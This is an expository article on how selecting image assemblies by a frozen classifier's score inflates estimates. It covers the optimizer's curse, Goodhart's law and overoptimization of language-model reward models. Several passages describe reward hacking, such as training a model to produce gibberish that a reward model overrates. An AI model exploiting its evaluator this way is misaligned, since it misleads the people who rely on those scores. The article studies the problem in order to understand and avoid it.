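# How proxy estimates from chimeric inputs become adversarial search against a learned evaluator

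## Scoring an assembled input instead of measuring the thing itself

People often use a trained model to score an input assembled from pieces of other inputs, then rely on the score instead of measuring the thing itself. They do this in research on how image classifiers reach their decisions, in computer art, and in the construction of small training sets. The practice has no settled name, and relevant work is scattered across several fields.

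Suppose a researcher cuts one crop from each of four photographs of beagles, joins the crops in a two-by-two grid and runs an image classifier with 1,000 classes on the result. The classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 0.93, and the researcher uses a standard conversion to report this as the amount of class information in the four crops. If all 1,000 classes are equally likely beforehand, "beagle" starts with a probability of 0.001, so the picture raises the logarithm of that probability by ln 0.93 − ln 0.001, or about 6.8 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) out of a possible 6.9. The arithmetic is correct, but the researcher has not checked whether the crops hold that much information for a person or a different classifier.

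*On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same substitution. It defines usable information as how much an image reduces uncertainty about its label, for the best predictor in a permitted family of observers. To make this computable, it restricts the family to humans and one pretrained classifier. In practice, the dataset's own label replaces the human, and the score is the classifier's loss on that label. The method scores each crop separately and then joins the best ones, whereas the researcher with the beagles scores the finished grid.

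The classifier in both cases is an evaluator, a trained model whose output is used as a score. Other evaluators rate how well a picture fits a caption, or predict how much a person would like an answer (a reward model). The evaluator is frozen: its weights stay fixed while inputs are scored and chosen, so the same input always gets the same error, and scoring it again does not average that error away. The target quantity is what someone wants to know. For the beagles, it could be how reliably people name the breed from the four crops, or how accurate a new classifier becomes after training on them. These two quantities can differ, and measuring either takes far longer than running a classifier once. A score used in place of such a measurement is a proxy estimate. The grid is a chimeric input, which is an input assembled from pieces of several inputs or from copies of one piece.

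### What people use the scores for

Researchers sometimes use an assembled image to estimate how much a fragment matters to a classifier. They paste the fragment into another picture, or tile a whole frame with copies of it, and record how the score for a class changes. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) describes a procedure that copies a highlighted region of a real image of class *i* into a counterpart image of class *j*, then checks whether the classifier now gives the hybrid a high probability for class *i*. The procedure repeats this test over a sequence of region sizes and adds up the changes in the prediction, so a small region with a large effect counts for more.

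Whether such a score is a proxy depends on the question. If someone wants to know how this classifier responds to this hybrid, the score measures that directly. It becomes a proxy estimate when someone uses it to estimate the fragment's value to people, to another model, or even to the same classifier on ordinary photographs.

People can also score combinations to estimate the best result that a set of parts allows. The closest published work is in art. *CLIP-CLOP* (Mirowski, Banarse et al., 2022) lets an artist supply a library of image patches and a text prompt, and a program then shifts, rotates and recolours the patches to maximise the collage's score for matching the prompt. The aim was to make pictures, and the work made no estimates. But a reader who took the final score as the best likeness those patches permit would be using it as a proxy estimate, and one rather vulnerable to error,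 because the program had adjusted every patch to raise that score.

Another case is the choice of synthetic data, where the target quantity is the accuracy of a model trained on the result. Sun and colleagues build small training sets from high-scoring crops. *FocusDD* (2025) similarly uses the image regions with the highest attention scores. *Foreground-Aware Dataset Distillation via Dual-Path Patch Selection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a step to decide, for each image, whether to crop at all.

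### How image models turn pixels into scores

An image is a grid of pixels, and a patch is a small rectangular piece of it. A classifier takes in the grid and puts out one number per class, the logit, which is the raw score for that class. The usual last step, softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 5, 3 and 0 into probabilities of roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006, and it converts logits of −5, −7 and −10 into the same probabilities because only the differences between logits matter. A softmax probability so describes how far one class leads the others, and a picture with weak evidence for every class can still get a confident label if the evidence for one class is a little less weak. Some classifiers convert each logit separately, so several classes can score high at once.

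Most of the older image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, so the output is large wherever the local pattern resembles the weights. The next layer does the same to the previous layer's output. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the original image that can affect it. With three-by-three grids, the field is three pixels across after one layer, five after two, seven after three, and much wider once the network also shrinks its maps. In the beagle grid, a unit whose receptive field lies inside one crop gets ordinary dog fur, but a unit whose field crosses a seam gets a combination that photographs rarely contain.

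A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, commonly of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Layers of attention then let every token draw on every other token, with weights that depend on their content, so even the first layer can combine information from distant parts of the image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a transformer can also leave out part of an image by running on fewer tokens, while a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels and must fill the gap with something.

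CLIP, the evaluator in the collage program, is an image-text model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. One encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and the matching score is how close the two lists are. CLIP needs no fixed list of classes, so it can score any picture against any phrase.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) introduced the term for deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that raised the network's prediction error and found changes too slight for a person to notice, many of which also misled other networks. *Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio et al., 2013) showed how to get malicious PDF files past learned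 detectors. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the idea to 2004 work on spam filters, which found that a few changes of wording could get a readable spam message past a linear classifier. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a search that did not have to start from a real picture. The search mutated images at random, kept whichever scored highest for each class, and produced patterns that no person could recognise but that the network labelled with over 99 per cent confidence. Definitions of an adversarial example often include an attacker who means to cause the mistake, but for proxy estimates, adversarial search means any procedure that looks for inputs on which a model's output is high and wrong, whatever its purpose.

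### Unfamiliar inputs and selected inputs

The researcher with the beagles can go wrong in two independent ways. The classifier may not have been trained on grids like these, so its scores on them may not track the target quantity. The researcher may also make many grids and keep the one that scores best, which favours grids whose scores are too high.

Unfamiliarity alone can make a score badly wrong, even when a researcher picks four crops at random, makes one grid and scores it once, without any selection. Jain and colleagues blacked out randomly chosen 16-by-16 patches of ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on the results. With half of each image gone, its predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was apparently responding to the mask, since a photograph covered in black squares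 looks somewhat like a crossword. Loss of content does not explain the result well, because predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first. A vision transformer that was given no tokens for the removed patches mostly kept its original predictions.

The error can go in either direction, and it is hard to guess which in advance. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes an example in which masking only the background lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.003, although the car is still in the picture. In contrast, *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) reports a classifier that gives fairly high scores to all classes at once when the image is entirely black. The size of these effects may not carry over to grids of real crops, which keep much more natural content than blacked-out photographs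 do.

Training can make such inputs familiar to a model. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches removed at random, masking changed its predictions far less often. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already proposed removing the supposedly important pixels and retraining the model on the result. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) trains a single model on patch deletions, then deletes one patch at a time and records the fall in the logit. But a retrained classifier can also learn from the mask itself. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) illustrates this with a task in which the classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". If the mask always covers the object, the classifier can infer the class from the mask's position alone. Instead of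 deleting a region, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) fills it with pixels from a paired source image, which keeps the test image closer to what a frozen detector normally receives.

Now suppose the classifier has been trained on many correctly labelled grids, so a new grid is as typical of its training data as a photograph. The researcher makes a thousand grids of beagle crops, scores them all and reports the highest score. Selection alone now inflates the reported score, because a grid can score highest by containing clear pictures of beagles or because the classifier makes a large error in its favour, and usually both contribute.

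Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, showed how far selection can go even with unedited photographs. For one of their two test sets, they took photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes and kept those that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the classes with high confidence. For the other, they kept photographs of known objects that the network got wrong. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 survived this filter, and the team picked 80 clear ones by hand from a shortlist. A DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, correctly identified only about 2 per cent of the pictures in this second set, while people identified roughly 90 per cent.

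The comparison with the beagle grids is limited because Hendrycks and colleagues knew the right answers and discarded everything the ResNet-50 got right, so their sets contain only errors. Someone who keeps the highest-scoring inputs without knowing the answers gets a mix of errors and good inputs, in a proportion that depends on the evaluator and the number of candidates.

*WILSON* (2026) describes a milder case in pathology. Its model trains on composites, eight-by-eight grids of tiles from microscope slides, so a composite is its normal input. But an abnormality score still determines which eight of 80 candidate tissue locations go into each composite, with a little random noise to vary the choice. A location whose score is mistakenly high is more likely to be included, however well the model processes composites.

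The two troubles resemble two categories in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), a paper on why measures fail once people optimise them. In the "regressional" category, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the "extremal" category, selection pushes towards extreme cases where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The fit is imperfect because both categories assume selection, and a person cutting and pasting images can make unfamiliar inputs without selecting anything. These problems aren't limited to images. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of a reward model that has learned to use length as a sign of quality, because informative answers tend to be long.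 Picking the answers it scores highest would then yield longer answers that are no better.

In practice the two problems often occur together. Li and colleagues take several random crops of an image, pad each with zeros up to the classifier's input size, and keep the crop with the highest score. At the common sizes of 112 pixels for a crop and 224 for the input, padding would fill three quarters of the frame. This is the sort of input that misled the ResNet in the masking experiments, and taking the maximum then favours whichever crop the classifier overrates. Even so, their training sets outperformed those made with Sun and colleagues' method in nearly all the settings they tried. Evidently, a score can rank crops well enough to be useful even when it is too high for the winning crop.

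## Why keeping the best-scoring input finds the evaluator's errors

The score of a winning input is too high on average, even if the evaluator's errors average zero over all the candidates. To see why, write the score of an input $x$ as

$$S(x) = V(x) + e(x)$$

Here $V(x)$ is the target quantity in the units of the score, and $e(x)$ is the evaluator's error. A large $V$ and a large $e$ both raise $S$, so the input with the largest $S$ tends to have a large $e$. The inflation is the value of $e$ for that input.

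Because the evaluator is frozen, the only randomness is in the pool of candidates. A different set of crops would produce different errors, and a larger set would usually produce more extreme ones.

### How much of the top score is error

Suppose $V$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean when $n$ is 10, 3.24 when it is 1,000 and 4.86 when it is 1,000,000. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the expected top scores in the first three rows below.

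| Candidates | Standard deviation of error | Expected top score | True value of the winner | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | about 10 | about 1 | about 9 |

Half of each top score in those three rows is inflation, because value and error vary equally and contribute equally to a high score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule for independent normal values and errors. When both have mean zero, it reads

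$$E[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of value and error. With equal spreads, searching harder is still worthwhile, since the winner's true value rises from 1.1 to 3.4 as the pool grows from ten to a million. A researcher who picks the top grid out of a million has made a good choice, and goes wrong only by reporting its value as 6.9.

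The last row shows what happens if the errors are three times as large. The figure of 3 is invented, but errors on unfamiliar inputs may well vary this much more, as suggested by the ResNet-50 that classified blacked-out photographs as crossword puzzles. The top score rises from 4.6 to about 10, but value now accounts for a tenth of the score, so the winner's true value falls from 2.3 to about 1. Comparing the two searches by their top scores would therefore favor the one with the worse result.

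Mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs in one pool makes this worse, because the inputs with the least reliable scores are the most likely to rank first. If a researcher adds ten grids with the larger errors to a thousand with the smaller ones, one of the ten will rank first slightly more than half the time.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

The same effect occurs without machine learning. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option's true value is lower than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls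 short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (2007) fixes a mistake in a simulation. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the chooser finds the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07. This is a problem for grids made from one small pool of crops, because they probably differ little in true value, so much of the difference between their scores may be error.

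In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse leads people to expect too much from their decisions, though the decisions themselves need not be bad. He also considers a decision tree in which someone makes a separate choice in each of many situations and then averages the estimates for the chosen options. The average is too high because every choice pushes it upward. The same would apply to a training set made by keeping the best-scoring crop from each of 1,000 photographs. Averaging the 1,000 winning scores would remove much of the random variation but none of the average inflation.

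Goodhart's law is a broader claim, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. When errors are independent and normal with equal spread, the law holds only weakly, because selecting on the score still improves the true value even though the score overstates it. The more serious form, in which pursuing the measure eventually damages the goal, requires a different kind of error.

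### Heavy tails and uneven errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, so occasional values can be enormous. If value and error are both normally distributed with equal spread, a score of 10 most likely consists of 5 from each, because two fairly unusual draws are far more probable together than one draw of 10. If the error has a heavy tail instead, a single huge error becomes the more probable explanation for a high score.

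For example, let $V$ stay normal with standard deviation 1, and let the error follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail. The most likely true value is then about 1.2 for a score of 3, about 0.4 for a score of 10, and 0.04 for a score of 100. The most likely true value rises with the score only up to a point, and a very high score mostly indicates a large error.

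Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assumed that the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail of a common type, and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. If someone keeps only inputs that score above a threshold, the average true value of those inputs approaches the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept inputs grows without limit.

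A true value often has an upper limit, since an answer can't be more than correct. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for best-of-n selection (generating $n$ candidates and keeping the one with the highest score), again assuming that error and true value are independent. With normal errors, the winner's true value approaches the maximum as $n$ grows. With exponential-tailed errors it rises to a plateau, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average.

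None of these cases makes selection worse than picking at random in the long run. That can happen if the evaluator's errors vary more for bad inputs than for good ones, because bad inputs then supply most of the extreme scores. Gui and colleagues proved that even normal errors can have this effect. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimated when it sets in for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores. Correct answers score $a$ points higher on average, but the standard deviation is $b$ points larger for wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

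$$n^\star = e^{a^2/(2b^2)}$$

If correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.25, the turning point is about 3,000 candidates. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3, it is about 260. A small change in the spread of the errors can move the turning point a long way, so it is hard to guess a safe number of candidates beforehand.

It is less clear whether real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal in most cases, although one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the whole score, not the error alone. They also doubted that real errors are independent of true value. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under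 Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of distributions that includes some with heavy tails, the gain in score from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log $n$. Such a bound limits how far a finite pool can inflate the score, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner is good.

### The same maximisation as an attack

The standard adversarial attack on an image classifier starts with a photograph $x_0$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that maximises some score $S$, such as the score for a wrong class:

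$$\max_{\delta} \; S(x_0 + \delta) \quad \text{where } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Someone looking for the best grid from a pool of patches $P$ solves

$$\max_{x} \; S(x) \quad \text{where } x \in A(P)$$

where $A(P)$ is the set of all pictures that the assembly rule allows. The function is the same frozen evaluator in both problems, and only the set of allowed inputs differs.

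*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that researchers choose $\varepsilon$ so that the altered picture still belongs to its original class. Every allowed input therefore has the same true value, and any increase in $S$ is an increase in $e$. Grids, by contrast, differ in true value as well as in error, so part of the gain from searching through them can be real. An assembly search selects purely for error only if all the grids are equally good.

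Small changes are also only one possible constraint on an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists five, from unnoticeable changes to no constraint at all. One of the five lets the attacker submit anything that contains some required content, such as a cat, and an assembly rule is fairly close to this. Gilmer and colleagues define adversarial examples as requiring an attacker, but they also describe robustness to such inputs as an instance of Goodhart's law, which applies whatever the person searching intends.

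Engineers have the same problem when they use a model trained on past results to search for new designs. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that the search can move into regions where the model has seen little data and is unreliable. The engineers aren't trying to fool the model, yet the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) describes a method that deliberately looks for "adversarial" designs by gradient ascent. Gradient ascent changes a design step by step in whatever direction raises its predicted value. Many attacks on classifiers work this way, and it is also an obvious way to look for a good design.

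An experiment on reward models separates the effect of search from the effect of unfamiliar input. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. Answers by GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, scored 17.5 on average, while sequences of 2,048 random tokens scored −3.4. Keeping the best of eight random sequences raised the average only to −2.3. The researchers then trained a language model to produce high-scoring text, with a fixed scrambling of its tokens so that the result was gibberish. Its outputs averaged 43.8, and all 800 beat the GPT-5 answers to the same prompts.

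The reward model correctly gave random gibberish low scores, so unfamiliar input alone was not enough to cause an error. Training found rare gibberish that scored too high, using only the scores and not the reward model's weights or gradients. A collage program has at least that much information. However, training a model against the evaluator is a much stronger search than picking from a list, and the weak result for the best of eight shows that a little selection may find no errors.

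The comparison with an attack fails if nobody selects grids by their scores. A researcher who assembles one grid at random and reports its score may get a large error, but nothing favours an upward error. The same is true if someone scores many grids and reports every score, or chooses which grids to keep on other grounds before scoring them. The comparison also fails if the evaluator overrates every candidate by the same amount, because the best grid still gets the highest score and subtracting a constant would correct it.

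### Where a pipeline selects without seeming to

People may not notice that they are selecting on a score, because the selection can happen in an ordinary step of a pipeline.

- A top-k filter keeps the $k$ candidates with the highest scores. In the normal case with equal spreads, keeping ten out of 1,000 gives them an average inflation of about 1.9, not much below the 2.3 for the single best.
- A program that fills slots greedily picks the best patch for the first slot, then the best for the second given the first, and so on. It maximises the score once for every slot.
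- A program that starts from random numbers gives a different result for each seed. Someone who runs it twenty times and discards nineteen results has taken the best of twenty.
- A researcher may try several cut-offs for what counts as a good crop, then keep the one that leads to the highest final score.
- A researcher may also compare several recipes for making grids. If five recipes are equally good and their average scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the winner will look about 1.2 points better than it is.

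Averaging over more grids does not always solve the last problem. If a recipe tends to produce seams that the evaluator wrongly scores as evidence, its grids share that error and averaging does not remove it.

Successive selection steps also multiply the number of candidates searched. If a program keeps the best-scoring of ten crops from each of 100 photographs, then keeps the best-scoring of those 100 winners, the final crop is the best-scoring of 1,000, even though no step compares more than 100.

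The number of possible inputs grows much faster when they are built by combining pieces. With 100 patches and four slots, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible arrangements if patches can repeat, and about 94 million if they can't. Two grids that share three patches probably get similar scores, so these arrangements provide fewer than 100 million independent chances of a large error.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose a grid's score is the sum of four contributions, one for each slot, and that each patch has an independent, normally distributed contribution in each slot. Image models add up evidence from patches to some extent, though not this neatly. Under this assumption, only 400 numbers determine all 100 million scores. The best grid has the best patch in every slot and scores about 5.0 standard deviations above the average grid. The best of 100 million independent scores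 would be about 5.7 standard deviations above average, and the best of about two million would be about 5.0. The effective number of candidates is therefore a fiftieth of the nominal number, but still very large.

In this model, a program can find the best grid with 400 evaluations by trying all 100 patches in each slot while keeping the other slots fixed. A program can therefore search far more arrangements than the number of times it runs the evaluator.

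Errors shared by all candidates reduce their effective number further. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 exceeds the average by about as much as the best of 55 independent scores. The shared part of the error doesn't affect which candidate wins, but it remains in the winner's score.

### Measured curves of overoptimization

The most detailed measurements of this effect come from reward models for language, where researchers can easily produce thousands of candidates. They call it overoptimization when further selection on the score lowers the true value.

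For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers needed a true value that they could look up for every answer, which was too expensive with people. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. Then they selected answers with the smaller models and recorded the gold score of the winners. To describe the amount of selection, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it is log $n$ − ($n$ − 1)/$n$, and its square root $d$ serves as a distance. The gold score followed

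$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the evaluator. It rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls below its starting point after $d = \alpha/\beta$.

The researchers chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The extrapolation is smaller than it sounds because $d$ increases only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger evaluators had smaller values of $\beta$, and more training data also reduced overoptimization. Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

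Independent normal errors can't explain a curve that turns down, because they make the true value rise steadily with the score. The researchers attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike the evaluators' training data, although they did not test this directly. Their gold standard was itself a model from the same family as the evaluators, so the two may share mistakes that people would notice. If so, the curves make the evaluators look better than they are.

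Later work examined how the evaluator's training data limits useful selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence that the selection may use. Once $K$ exceeds log $M$, searching harder cannot raise this limit and may start to exploit errors. They trained evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With noise-free labels, the square root of log $M$ accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest evaluator, log $M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the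 exact formula. If the gain really is proportional to the square root of log $M$, an evaluator trained on a thousand comparisons would need a trillion to double it.

The theory treats candidates as independent draws from a normal distribution. Grids that share patches are not independent, so the formula does not directly give a safe number of grids to try.

How often selection does harm seems to depend on the task and the size of the search. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One model did best when choosing between two programs, and lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy when choosing among 32. Three others did harm with two or more candidates, with losses of roughly 8 to 17 points.

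Yano and colleagues used much larger pools, with 10,000 answers to each problem in mathematics and programming, and tested six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a pattern that causes a large enough search to fail. Accuracy fell with more candidates in some settings. The two sets of results are compatible because a search through $n$ candidates depends mainly on the top $1/n$ of the score distribution. A test with 32 candidates can therefore miss the problem in an evaluator that overrates one bad answer in a thousand.

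For the same reason, an evaluator's average accuracy can hide the problem. Gui and colleagues calculate that with 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of the distribution about half the time. In one of their simulations, selection did harm even though the evaluator ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly. Ordinary ranking accuracy can still give some warning, however, because on real reward models it predicted which combinations would fail about as well as a measure designed for the top of the distribution did.

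Training a model against an evaluator can also create a large gap between the score and the true value. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports this for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Language models trained to maximize these scores reached nearly perfect ones while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in score came from changes in style.

In the test most relevant to unfamiliar inputs, Gui and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the evaluator's input. They used 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When a reward model called Tulu received each problem with its answer, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and then hardly changed. When it received the answers alone, accuracy peaked at four candidates and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. Hiding the problem's text but keeping the usual conversation layout caused no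 clear decline, so the missing problem does not fully explain the fall. The altered layout may have been partly to blame. If so, changing the format without changing the answers can greatly reduce the number of candidates an evaluator can choose from before accuracy falls.

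## How image models add up evidence from separate patches

The estimate of two million effective candidates in a pool of 100 patches assumed that a grid's score is the sum of one contribution from each patch. This is very nearly true by construction in an image classifier called BagNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built it to trace exactly how each part of a photograph contributes to the decision.

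BagNet revives a method from before deep learning, when the most successful systems for recognising objects counted how often each kind of local feature occurred in an image and ignored where it occurred, much as a simple text classifier counts words and ignores their order. The best of these systems had the right label among its five highest-scoring classes for about 75 per cent of ImageNet images, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

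### A classifier that averages over patches

BagNet processes an image in four steps.

1. A convolutional network turns every patch of $q$ by $q$ pixels into a list of 2,048 numbers. The patches overlap. The network is a ResNet-50 with most of its three-by-three convolutions swapped for one-by-one convolutions, which keeps the receptive field from growing beyond $q$ pixels. Brendel and Bethge tried 9, 17 and 33 pixels.
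2. A linear classifier multiplies those numbers by a set of weights for each class and adds up the products, so every patch gets its own logit for every class.
3. The network averages the patch logits over all positions to get the image's logits.
4. Softmax turns the image's logits into probabilities.

If $f(p_i)$ is the list of numbers for patch $i$, $w_c$ the weights for class $c$ and $N$ the number of patches, the image's logit is

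$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(p_i)$$

Nothing in this formula depends on where a patch is or which patches surround it.

BagNet reached 87.6 per cent top-5 accuracy with 33-pixel patches. With 17-pixel patches, each covering about 0.6 per cent of the image, it reached 80.5 per cent, roughly the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for image recognition. Later classifiers are more accurate, but BagNet is still a useful model of the mechanism because its arithmetic is simple.

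Brendel and Bethge also identified the patches with the highest logits for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. Text was the main evidence for "book jacket", so T-shirts and websites with writing on them also scored highly. These features help on ordinary photographs, where fingers against green often come with a fish, but a person assembling an image can include the fingers without the fish.

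### Why the best patch repeated gets the highest logit

If an image's logit is the mean of its patch logits, the highest-scoring assembly repeats the highest-scoring patch in every position, because a mean can't exceed the largest value in it.

Suppose four patches have logits of 6, 5, 2 and −1 for "beagle". A grid with one of each has a logit of (6 + 5 + 2 − 1)/4 = 3, and a grid with four copies of the first has a logit of 6. If each patch can appear at most twice, the highest-scoring grid has two copies of each of the top two patches and a logit of 5.5. The logit rises as the grid loses variety, although a person would learn less about the dog from four copies of one ear than from an ear, a muzzle, a paw and a tail.

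Brendel and Bethge similarly remark that an image of only five unconnected wheels would give a model of this kind more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because the model ignores whether there is also a frame and a saddle. This is strictly true only if wheels are stronger evidence than the parts they replace.

The result applies to the logit, and a search for the highest probability can select a different grid. Suppose patch A has logits of 6 for "beagle", 6 for "basset hound" and 0 for "foxhound", while patch B has 6, 0 and 6. A grid of either patch alone gives "beagle" a probability of about 0.50, because a rival class has the same logit. A grid with two copies of each has average logits of 6, 3 and 3, which raises the probability to 0.91 because averaging lowers the rival logits but not the one for "beagle". Anyone who reports the best grid should therefore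 state whether the search maximised the logit or the probability.

BagNet doesn't need very large patch logits to be accurate. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch logit with a one if it exceeded a threshold and a zero if it didn't, and at some thresholds the top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 per cent of the original. With this kind of score, the search could still reach the maximum by filling the image with copies of any patch above the threshold, but it would gain nothing extra from a patch with an extremely high logit.

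### What averaging does to the errors

Suppose each patch's logit, like a grid's score, is a true value plus an error. If an image contains $m$ different patches with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If the image contains $m$ copies of one patch, every copy has the same error, so the standard deviation of the average error remains $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 2$, sixteen different patches with independent errors reduce it to 0.5, while sixteen copies of one patch leave it at 2. The assembly with the highest logit repeats a single patch, so averaging does not reduce its error.

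Choosing patches by score removes part of that protection even when the patches differ. Suppose a pool of 100 patches has normally distributed values and errors, independent and each with a standard deviation of 1. As with whole grids, half of a winning score is then error on average, about 1.8 for the best-scoring patch and about 1.1 for the mean of the 16 best. The mixture's error is more predictable, with a standard deviation of 0.18 compared with 0.71 for the single patch, so subtracting the expected error works much better for the mixture.

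Errors shared across patches remain in either case. If a classifier treats fingers as evidence for a tench, it will make that mistake on all sixteen crops, even if each shows a different hand.

### How closely ordinary networks follow the same rule

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet with networks that have no built-in limit on patch size. The closest match was VGG-16, an older 16-layer convolutional network, whose logits had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. The two networks could still have reached similar answers in different ways, so Brendel and Bethge ran more direct tests.

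One test scrambled the layout of each image but kept its local features. Cutting up the images would have created artificial edges, so the test used a texture-synthesis algorithm. This generates a new image whose hidden-layer statistics, pooled over all positions, match those of the original. The results look like surfaces and fragments of the original scattered at random. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 per cent to 79.4 per cent, while people found many of the images much harder to recognise. The test probably overstates how well VGG-16 handles scrambled images, because the algorithm relies on features from that family of networks. The algorithm doesn't work well for ResNet or DenseNet architectures, so there is no comparable figure for them.

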